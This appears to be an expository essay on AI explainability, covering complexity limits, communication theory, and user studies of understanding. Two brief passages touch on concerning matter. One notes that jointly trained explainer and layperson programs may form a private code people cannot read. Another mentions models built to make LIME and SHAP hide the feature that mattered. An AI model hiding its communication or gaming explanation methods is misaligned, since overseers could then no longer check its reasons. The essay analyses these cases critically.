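Rao states that any explanation simpler than the system has worst-case and expected errors above zero. This is correct for worst-case error, but expected error can be zero if the explanation is wrong only on inputs that never occur. For example, if the operator moves the shuttle to a route without schools, the 64 awkward situations disappear, and "It brakes when someone is ahead" is right every time. Rao's proof for expected error assumes that correcting the outputs for the missing inputs would take fewer bits than leaving them out had saved, which isn't guaranteed.

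The exception matters because real systems receive only a small part of their possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and no camera on the shuttle will record them. Another of Rao's results accounts for this. Suppose 1,000 numbers describe each input, but real inputs vary in only about ten independent ways. For a smooth function and a permitted error δ, the required length of the explanation then grows no faster than roughly (1/δ)^10, instead of (1/δ)^1000. At δ = 0.1, this much smaller bound still allows billions of bits.

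A more basic problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function. Finding a short program for f shows that K(f) is at most that program's length, but a shorter one might exist. In general, nobody can show that a network is too complicated for an explanation of a given length.

It is also a poor measure of what people find difficult. Rao equates it with the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function, but the two can differ greatly. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, given an impossible amount of time. Someone could read the entire program and have no idea why it chooses one move over another. A telephone directory is long and irregular, yet anyone can look up a number in it. The eight-term price formula in the apartment experiments was also short, but people who saw it were worse at predicting the model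 than people who saw no formula. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge part of the problem when they list as a limitation that their theory ignores how long a program takes to run.

Perhaps the most important objection is that users rarely ask about the whole model. In Sarkar's example, an employee explains that she was late because her bus was cancelled and she had to walk. Her explanation leaves out nearly everything about her mind and her morning, but her employer does not need those details. Sarkar concludes that explainability is probably in a race with complexity and may never win, but that this is less of a problem than it seems.

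An explanation made for a particular purpose is better judged by how well it serves that purpose than by how much of the model it reproduces. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring how much an explanation could improve a specific decision, and applies this measure to two earlier experiments in which an AI system assisted people. When people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, all three types of explanation improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what they could already tell for themselves, and didn't help. The paper reanalyzed finished experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts the results of new ones.

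### When an omission misleads

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", and that people should stop using them for high-stakes decisions. The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that science relies on useful falsehoods of the same kind. The ideal gas law, for instance, assumes that the particles of a gas never interact. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. The false assumption makes the law simpler and shows which factors matter. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations. Fleisher thinks that methods like LIME produce them too, because they simplify the model, pick out the features that made a difference and concentrate on one pattern of cause and effect. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, summarises his argument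 and examines how far it applies.

Sullivan agrees that explanations can be idealisations but says that idealisations can fail. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. Sullivan adopts an account of idealisation on which a distortion is legitimate if it affects only things that make no difference to the result. The gas law meets this condition within its proper range, but the nitrogen model did not, because the five-kilometre limit changed how much of the pollution was attributed to farms.

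She offers three ways to apply this to AI. The first requires the explanation to give the same output as the model for every input, which Rao's theorem rules out for any explanation simpler than the model. The second, which she calls elimination, removes from the input the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. The third requires only that a test like these succeed with a high enough probability.

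"It brakes when someone is ahead" matches the shuttle's behavior in 93.75% of situations, so it would pass a probabilistic test with a threshold of 90%. It fails the elimination test for the rainy evening because it leaves out the wet road, the darkness and the school, without which the shuttle would not have stopped. The explanation that names those three conditions passes. Elimination is the better test for a passenger asking about that stop.

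Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captured elimination, but a measure called distortion, from Macdonald and colleagues, comes close. Distortion is zero when the output stays the same for all the values tried for the omitted inputs. Sullivan doubts that LIME and a related method, SHAP, would reliably pass such a test, partly because other researchers have built models that make both methods hide the feature that mattered most. In one comparison she cites, the best method of this type agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time.

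An explanation may also pass the test and still mislead someone who doesn't know its limits. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressure, but a passenger who hears "it stops for people" has no way of knowing that the sentence has exceptions. She may conclude on the next wet night that the shuttle is faulty. An explanation can mislead without anyone intending it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, attributes deceptive explanations partly to technical limitations, human biases and the priorities of organisations, as well as to malice. Adding "usually" would warn the passenger but not tell her when the exception applies.

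Making an explanation more faithful can make it less useful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that detects fake reviews, describes both extremes: explanations that are faithful to the model but unusable, and friendly stories that have little connection to what the model did.

### What regulators can ask for

According to Rao's "regulatory impossibility" theorem, no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Rao argues that an unrestricted system may exceed any limit on the complexity humans can interpret. Every explanation within that limit must then contain errors, and Rao adds that these stop being negligible as the gap between the system's complexity and the limit widens.

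The last step doesn't follow, because the minimum error Rao derives is the smallest amount by which any single output could change, which is the same for a narrow gap as for a wide one. For a yes/no decision, one wrong answer brings the worst-case error to 1, so the theorem holds for a regulator who tolerates no mistake on any conceivable input. If the output is a price, the smallest possible change may be a cent, which most people would call negligible. If the regulator cares about average error, the theorem sets no minimum.

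Rao's other assumptions are also open to question. Rao takes unlimited capability to mean unlimited complexity, but the perfect chess program would be very capable and very short. Rao also treats the limit of human understanding as a single number of bits, but the same person may follow a long story and get lost in a short formula.

Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction of this kind, because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, while the systems must also remain accurate. But users can interpret an output without a simpler function that reproduces every output, and "sufficient" transparency is a lower standard than zero error.

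A more modest version of Rao's claim is sound. A law that caps both the length and the error of explanations may be impossible to satisfy for some systems. Regulators could not always tell in advance which systems these are, because nobody can compute the shortest adequate explanation. Rao's practical advice avoids much of this difficulty. It says the rules should specify, for each purpose, which inputs the explanation has to cover, how much error is tolerable and what form it may take. For example, a regulator could require the shuttle's operator to explain exactly what the shuttle does when nobody is ahead. One sentence would cover all 512 such situations: "If nobody is in front, it stops only when the road is wet, it is dark and a school is near."

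## Why can an honest and knowledgeable explainer still fail?

An explainer who knows the answer, wants to share it, and has picked the right facts can still fail to get them across. The user may miss part of the explanation, or may hear all of it and take it to mean something else. The explainer may also run out of time before finding a starting point that the user understands.

### Signal, meaning and effect

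*The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) describes communication as a chain. A source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, the signal crosses a channel, and a receiver turns it back into a message for its destination. Noise is any unintended change to the signal. When the shuttle announces why it stopped, the loudspeaker is the transmitter, the air is the channel, the passenger's ear is the receiver, and the sound of rain on the roof is noise.

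Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a way to measure the damage. Suppose the shuttle has 16 announcements, all equally likely. Before it speaks, the passenger's uncertainty about the message is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the rain always leaves her with four announcements that fit what she heard equally well, log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty remain. Shannon called this remainder the equivocation. In general,

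information received = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the message X before the signal Y arrives, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left afterward. In this case, the signal conveys two bits of information about the message.

Shannon proved that a sender can overcome noise. Every channel has a capacity, the most information it can carry per second. Below that rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes, but above it some uncertainty always remains. Ordinary language is already redundant, which is why readers can correct most misprints. The shuttle could also repeat its message.

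Repetition does not help if the passenger hears every word but misunderstands. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, distinguishes three problems. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols are transmitted. The semantic problem is how closely the receiver's interpretation matches the sender's intended meaning. The effectiveness problem is whether that meaning affects the receiver's conduct as the sender wanted. Shannon's theorems are about the technical problem. Suppose the passenger clearly hears "There is a school nearby" and concludes that the shuttle detected children, when it only looked up the distance to a building on its map. The equivocation is zero, but she has the wrong explanation. Even if she had understood, she might still have pulled the emergency handle.

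A message can be transmitted accurately and still be misunderstood. Shannon's theory assumes that both ends use known, fixed rules for encoding and decoding, but Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, points out that people's rules are private and can drift apart without either person noticing. Asking may not reveal the difference. In Weaver's example, one man asks "Do you now understand me?" and the other says "Certainly, I do", perhaps without having understood the question. Weaver thought explanations could reduce this difficulty to a tolerable size but never remove it, since they are presumably "never more than approximations" to the ideas they explain.

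Weaver also suggested that an audience, like a channel, has a limited capacity, and that a speaker who exceeds it confuses the audience about the whole message, not only the excess. He offered this as an analogy, without proof, but it fits what happened to people who saw all eight coefficients in the apartment experiments.

Explainers are also poor judges of what others already know. Abbaschian cites a study in which people tapped out familiar tunes and greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them. An engineer who has worked on the shuttle's map for years may likewise think the meaning of "school nearby" is obvious.

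In conversation, people catch many of these mistakes. A survey of twelve languages, also cited by Abbaschian, found that someone stops to clear up a problem of hearing or understanding about every 1.4 minutes. But in an experiment by Corti and Gillespie, people did so less often when they knew a program had generated the words they were hearing. If that holds more widely, misunderstandings of a machine's explanation are more likely to go unnoticed than misunderstandings of a person's.

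### The search for a shared concept

An explainer has to find something familiar to the user to start from, even if the two agree on the meaning of every word they both know. Suppose an engineer has a short consultation in which to explain a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, to a doctor. The doctor is familiar with second opinions, so the engineer could start there. If the engineer starts with the mathematics instead, the consultation may end before they get past it.

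*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) treats explanation as a search. The explainer knows N_R concepts, including the one to be explained. The user knows N_K of the others, but the explainer doesn't know which. The explainer tries one concept at a time. If the user knows it, the explainer can connect it to the concept being explained, and the explanation succeeds. Otherwise the explainer tries another.

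To find the expected number of steps, imagine the N_R − 1 candidate concepts in a random order. The shared concepts divide the unshared ones into N_K + 1 runs, one before the first shared concept, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. Some runs may be empty, but all have the same average length, (N_R − 1 − N_K)/(N_K + 1). The explainer works through the first run and succeeds on the next step, so the expected number of steps is

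E(T) = (N_R − 1 − N_K)/(N_K + 1) + 1 = N_R/(N_K + 1)

For an explainer with 1,000 concepts, this gives the averages below. The last column is the chance of success for a user who gives up after 20 steps.

| Shared concepts | Average steps needed | Chance of success within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2% |
| 9 | 100 | 17% |
| 99 | 10 | 88% |

The first few shared concepts matter most. Going from one to nine saves 400 steps on average, while the next 90 concepts save only 90 more.

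Truong and colleagues also give a formula for success at step t:

N_K / ((N_R − 1) − (t − 1))

This is the chance of success at step t if every earlier step has failed, as the paper's text makes clear, although its notation presents it as the probability that the search ends at step t. With one shared concept among 999 candidates, this chance rises from 1 in 999 at the first step to certainty at the last, whereas the search is equally likely to end at any step. The formula for the average is still correct.

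### When it makes sense to give up

Each attempt to find a shared concept takes time, and neither the explainer nor the user knows how many concepts they share. Each failure suggests that they share fewer than they had hoped. Suppose that at the start any number of shared concepts, from none to all of them, seems equally likely. The chance that the next concept is shared is then 1/2 at first, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two, and so on. If a successful explanation is worth the time of ten attempts, they should stop after eight failures, when the next attempt has a one-in-ten chance and its expected benefit no longer exceeds the time it takes. Given what they know, they can be right to stop even if they share many concepts.

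Explainers who are confident about how much they share with the user have reason to keep trying for longer, because each failure eliminates one candidate without much changing their estimate of how many good ones remain. Truong and colleagues simulated an explainer with 300 concepts who expected to share ten of them with the user. The expected benefit of another attempt at first rose with each failure when the explainer was fairly sure of this number, but fell from the start when the explainer was unsure.

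Truong and colleagues say that stopping is optimal as soon as the next step takes more effort than its expected benefit is worth. This is true if the chance of success keeps falling, but it can be wrong for a confident explainer. Suppose both sides know that exactly one of 999 concepts is shared, and the explanation is worth the effort of 600 steps. The first step's expected benefit is worth only 600/999 of a step's effort, so under the rule they should not start. But the whole search would take only 500 steps on average, so they should go ahead.

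The model also implies that a more knowledgeable explainer may do worse. If an explainer shares nine concepts with the user, it needs 100 steps on average when it knows 1,000 concepts, but 1,000 steps when it knows 10,000, because it has more wrong places to start. If the explainer who knows 10,000 concepts shares 99 of them with the user, the average falls back to 100 steps. Extra knowledge is therefore a handicap only if the user shares too little of it. That is plausible for a specialised diagnostic system, but less so for a language model, which has learned from a vast range of human writing and so presumably shares more concepts with almost any user.

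### How much the search model assumes

In the main version of the model, every concept is linked to every other, so the explainer can move directly between any two. In real knowledge, some of these links are missing. Truong and colleagues argue that missing links can only make explanation harder, because the explainer has to follow the links that exist and may reach a dead end.

Links between concepts don't necessarily make it harder for the explainer to find the ones the user shares. If the shared concepts are scattered at random and the explainer can reach every concept, the order in which it tries them doesn't change the average number it tries. Links may even help. A doctor who recognises "vote" probably also knows "majority", and a good teacher uses such clues to guess where to look, but the explainer in the model doesn't have them. Links do make the search harder if they lead away from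 what the user knows, or if some concepts are cut off from the rest.

The other main assumption, which favours the explainer, is that once the explainer has found a shared concept, the user will accept any chain of ideas from it to the new one, however long. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that real people may resist a new idea or a complicated explanation. One familiar concept may also not be enough. For example, a passenger who knows what a school is still has to understand that the shuttle stopped because three conditions held at the same time.

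Truong and colleagues conclude that people will always have to take some of what AI systems produce on trust, and they recommend that developers build up track records that others can check. Their model shows that honest people with common ground can fail to find it in time, but not how often this happens, because they have no measurements of how many concepts real explainers try or share.

### Explanation without access

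The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that people form their own thoughts in response to what others say and never have direct access to anyone else's. In his view, communication transfers nothing from one mind to another. It consists of information (what someone selects), utterance (how they express it) and understanding (what the recipient makes of it).

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, apply these ideas to AI. Information is the facts that an explainer extracts from a model, such as which inputs mattered most. The utterance is the form in which the explainer presents them, perhaps a chart or a counterfactual sentence. The explainer controls both, but understanding depends on the recipient and the setting. In their example, how a doctor interprets a prediction on a screen depends heavily on the hospital's protocols. A passenger might find "the road was wet" reassuring,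 while a lawyer might take the same sentence as evidence that the operator knew of a danger. Under Shannon's model, both transmissions would be successful.

This theory describes how explanations go wrong but doesn't predict how often. It also sets a low standard for success. Keenan and Sokol say communication succeeds if the recipient can accept or reject the information with enough confidence for the situation. A passenger who has misunderstood could meet that standard.

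*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) uses Luhmann's theory to argue that an opaque system can be explainable. People explain themselves by restating what they did and why in terms that suit the listener, without revealing what their neurons were doing. Esposito considers it a double standard to demand more of machines. On her account, a program can explain a system's decisions afterwards without making the system transparent, and the explanation succeeds if users understand enough to respond, object or ask for more.

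The main objection is that such an explanation may be unfaithful. Keenan and Sokol say this risk is common when a separate model supplies the explanation. Esposito accepts that the information users receive will in most cases differ from what the machine used. This is a problem for her because she wants people to be able to contest decisions, and plausible reasons that played no part in a decision give them little help.

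A false explanation doesn't make a system explainable in the sense used here, but a weaker version of Esposito's claim still holds. Users may not need access to the system themselves, but someone has to check that the explanation is true, and access makes that easier.

### An explanation game and its private codes

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, measure explanations by what the recipient can do with them. Their game has three players. A classifier labels a text, for instance by marking a film review as positive or negative. An explainer picks out a few words from the text. A layperson sees these words and guesses which label the classifier chose, whether or not that label was right. The explainer and the layperson can each be a person or a program. Their measure is the communication success rate:

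CSR = (texts for which the layperson's guess matches the classifier's label) / (all texts)

A high score doesn't guarantee that the words explain anything. Suppose researchers train two programs together, one as explainer and one as layperson, and reward them only for matching guesses. Training could produce a private code in which "the" stands for a positive review and "of" for a negative one. The layperson would be right every time, but the words wouldn't show why the classifier chose the label, and a person who didn't know the code couldn't use them.

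Treviso and Martins took precautions against such codes. They banned common words like "the" from the messages and limited how often the explainer could see the classifier's label during training. They also penalised the explainer if it could not predict the classifier's internal representation of the text.

People then took the place of the layperson program, using 200 texts from each of two collections. On film reviews, the jointly trained explainer sent fewer than three words on average. People matched the classifier's answer 96.75% of the time, almost as often as the program trained with the explainer, which scored 98.5%. The other task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task the program scored 93.5% and people only 58%. People scored between 65.75% and 72.5% with three other methods of choosing words to explain the same classifier.

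The gap between 93.5% and 58% suggests that the two programs had developed a partly private code despite the precautions. Treviso and Martins did not test for such a code and concluded only that the task needs more sophisticated explainers. The layperson program may instead have learned real statistical patterns that people don't know about. Either way, a test with a program as the user would have badly overestimated how well the explanations worked for people.

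The score also depends on how easy the label is to guess. Ten words picked at random from a news story were enough for a program standing in for a layperson to match the classifier's choice of topic 92% of the time. Longer messages improved the score only up to a point. Given the whole text, the program can classify the story itself without knowing anything about the classifier.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

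An AI system may also rely on concepts that people lack, which leaves an explainer with no shared concept to start from. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero, and they could examine its network, its games and earlier versions from its training. They still needed a new method to find the concepts that people lacked.

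They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, on the network's internal values. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and some inferior lines, and searched for the simplest v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ is the list of internal values for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ is the list for the matching position in an inferior line. A concept of this kind is something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

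Many of the results were useless or already familiar. To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns in human games did. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

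Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts, with each working on three or four. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

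| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Performance got better on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

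Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. They note that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested the second possibility, but the study had none. The researchers did make this comparison for the computer pupil, which learned more from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random ones.

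The results nevertheless suggest that people can learn a concept for which they have no word. In one position, most players would continue attacking the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. For another concept, they admit that it may not be clear what the example positions have in common. A grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before learning that concept and two of four afterward.

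The examples worked without a shared vocabulary, but the grandmasters already knew almost everything else they needed. They could look at a line of play and see for themselves why it was strong. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they expected only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn such concepts. They say other people may need to be taught differently.

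## How can we tell whether a user has taken in an explanation?

Schut and colleagues judged the grandmasters by how they did on new puzzles. Many studies of AI explanations instead ask users how well they understand, and people are often wrong about this.

A passenger may notice the shuttle's message without understanding it, or feel that she understands it without being able to use it, so noticing, felt understanding and use need separate measures. To find out whether she noticed the message, researchers can track her eyes or ask her afterwards what it said. To measure felt understanding, they ask her to rate it on a scale. To test whether she can use the explanation, they can describe a situation and ask her what the shuttle will do (forward simulation), or show her one stop with its explanation and ask what would have happened on a dry road (counterfactual simulation). *Limitations of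 Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes the distinction between these two tests to Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal.

### Watching where people look

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors chose doses of two drugs, then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then change the doses. Some recommendations were unsafe. Camera glasses recorded each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.

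The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. An explanation drew about 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to confirm a difference. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found each explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. A study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but the result is a reason not to treat a high rating as proof that someone read the explanation.

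Looking is also weak evidence of understanding. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong on six of them. Half the participants had access to a card describing which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for. When the advice was wrong, these participants moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for the others, and looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3. Han and colleagues warn that such eye movements do not directly demonstrate comprehension and may also reflect uncertainty or a difficult case.

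A recall question tests a little more, because the passenger must have registered the words. But she could repeat "wet road, night, school" without realising that all three conditions had to hold. She may also have understood the message and then forgotten it.

### A confident passenger who predicts at chance

Suppose the passenger hears the full explanation and concludes that the shuttle stops whenever the road is wet. Her belief fits the only stop she has seen, so she rates her understanding at 6 out of 7. A researcher then describes eight situations with nobody ahead and asks her whether the shuttle will brake in each.

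| Situations | What the shuttle does | Her prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four: wet road, night, school near | Brakes | Brakes | 4 of 4 |
| Two: wet road, daytime, school near | Keeps going | Brakes | 0 of 2 |
| Two: wet road, night, no school near | Keeps going | Brakes | 0 of 2 |

She gets four out of eight, the average score for tossing a coin.

Her score depends heavily on which situations the researcher picks. If the last four had been on dry roads, she would have scored eight out of eight with the same false belief. If the researcher had picked moments at random from the shuttle's working day, anyone who always answered "keeps going" would have been right about empty streets more than 99% of the time. A useful test therefore includes situations where likely misunderstandings lead to wrong answers. It also needs more than eight questions, because someone guessing will get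 six or more right about one time in seven.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate how well they understand devices and natural phenomena, and lower their ratings once they have to explain how these work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who had read AI explanations.

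The participants acted as private lenders. A table showed them 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanations came from SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the facts about the borrower. Colours in the table showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimated risk. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also load more requests and try out imaginary borrowers.

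Participants then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did so online alone. The online group also rated their understanding before seeing any explanations.

| Stage | Average rating, with moderator | Average rating, online |
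|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. The online group had spent less than half as long exploring the explanations, yet they were more confident in their answers. Neither writing an account nor taking the test significantly changed their ratings, but 67% of them lowered their rating after seeing their results.

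The ratings and scores conflict less than they first appear to. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others. Someone could know that and still not pick the right one of five risk bands, as most of the questions required. Participants' wrong answers were also closer to the truth than guesses would have been. The bigger problem is that nobody took the prediction test before seeing the explanations. The explanations made the online group feel they understood more, but the study can't show whether they improved the group's predictions.

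Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how the quality of an explanation affects this relationship. They simulated an AI that sorted graphs into two classes, and highlighted the part of each graph that the AI had supposedly used. Because they had built the AI's rule, they could control how much of the highlighting was correct: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of the 200 participants saw highlighting at one of these levels, practised on 20 graphs with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

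Participants predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some of them did well. Their ratings of their own understanding correlated with their scores only when the highlighting was fully correct. This exploratory finding is worrying because users seldom know how faithful an explanation is, so they can't tell whether their own sense of understanding is reliable.

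### A scale for perceived predictability

Most studies use rating questions that nobody has validated. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a more careful scale for one part of felt understanding, the feeling that one can predict what a system will do. They started with 60 candidate statements and reduced them to six after expert reviews, interviews and a trial with 200 people. Users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. In substance, the statements are:

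- The system behaves in a predictable manner.
- I can tell which responses the system will likely give.
- I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves.
- Its earlier answers tell me how the system will probably answer me.
- I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions.
- There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior.

The first two statements are about prediction in general, the middle two about whether users have seen enough examples, and the last two about whether the system is consistent. People who rated one pair highly nearly always rated the others highly too, so averaging all six ratings into one score loses little information.

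In the trial, participants saw an imaginary program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Their scores differed considerably between versions that were easier and harder to predict, as they should if the scale is valid.

The results changed when another 200 people used a real program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up a score for each word and handled negation badly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. The correlation between their scale scores and the accuracy of their predictions was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

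In a more flexible statistical model that also accounted for trust and other ratings, higher scale scores did go with moderately better predictions. Schuff and colleagues conclude that scale scores predict accuracy but not the reverse. However, a simple correlation is the same in both directions, so this asymmetry comes from how they set up the two models. The scale may contain some information about accuracy, but nobody could use it alone to identify the people who understood the program.

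Two other results show how much people's confidence can differ from their ability. Participants who saw the important words highlighted felt better able to predict the program than those who saw the same information as bar charts, but their predictions were no better. Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions worse without lowering their scale scores. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook this for knowledge of the program. People had no such opinion of the coloured shapes to rely on.

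### Interval counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one alternative, such as "with a living area of 95 square metres, the predicted price would have been €50,000 lower". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres. Users might learn more about how the model behaves from a range, because it covers many cases at once.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested this with 236 people recruited online. The AI was a random forest that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. Participants received interval counterfactuals, single-point counterfactuals, scores for the importance of each feature, or no explanation. The experiment had three parts:

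1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the AI's estimate and any explanation, and then estimated the true price.
2. For 20 more, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. They got the answers and the explanation afterwards.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves, with a chance of a £50 gift card that depended on accuracy. In half of these cases, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

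In the first part, people with interval counterfactuals estimated prices more accurately than people without explanations, by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. The other two kinds of explanation did not produce a significant improvement. Röber and colleagues describe the interval group's improvement as better understanding of the model and call interval explanations superior. However, the interval group did not do significantly better than the groups given other explanations. Participants could also see the AI's estimate, so they could have improved just by staying closer to it. The second part tested understanding of the model more directly, and the groups did not differ in how well they predicted the AI's output.

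In the third part, people who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanations, but only when all ten features were visible. Their estimated odds of choosing it were 54 times higher, an effect so large that only its direction seems reliable. When three features were missing, every group chose the AI more than half the time, at similar rates.

Röber and colleagues infer that an explanation's effect depends on uncertainty. People who lack three facts about a house have good reason to let the AI decide, whatever explanations they saw earlier, so the intervals could add little. What participants learned from the intervals may also have been about features they could no longer see. The researchers did not ask participants why they chose the AI, so the experiment can't distinguish between these accounts. In either case, the intervals changed how much people relied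 on the AI without measurably improving their ability to predict it.

### What keeps an explanation from registering

One obstacle is too much information, such as the eight coefficients in the apartment experiments. One common finding in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, is that a moderate level of detail could help people understand an AI system.

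Unfamiliar charts are another obstacle. A standard SHAP chart uses position and colour to show the importance, direction, size and spread of every feature's effect. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of this and other kinds, with and without a description written by a language model. With the description, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gain was largest for those who had seen the fewest such charts before. The study did not test whether anyone read the charts more accurately. Clearer wording doesn't guarantee accuracy, since *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research in which people drew inaccurate conclusions from explanations that were very easy to understand.

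The type of explanation can also make it harder to understand. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that people reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. The Court of Justice had suggested counterfactuals to make credit scores easier to understand.

Some people have little motivation to read an explanation. Schuff and colleagues gave some participants a tool for typing in any sentence to see how the program would label it, and 21.3% of them never used it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants' attention to explanations depended on how surprising the AI's output was, contrary to its initial assumption that they would study every explanation with equal care. This is a sensible way to save effort, but people may overlook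 a bad reason for a conclusion they already share.

Timing also matters, especially for speech, because a passenger can't replay an announcement as she can reread a message on a screen. If an explanation arrives much later, she may no longer remember the stop.

### Can people predict a system without understanding it?

Asking users to predict outputs may be too narrow a test of understanding. A passenger who rides the shuttle every day may learn that it stops by the school on wet nights. She can then predict those stops without having heard any explanation, and without knowing whether the shuttle is responding to the wet road or to poor visibility in the rain.

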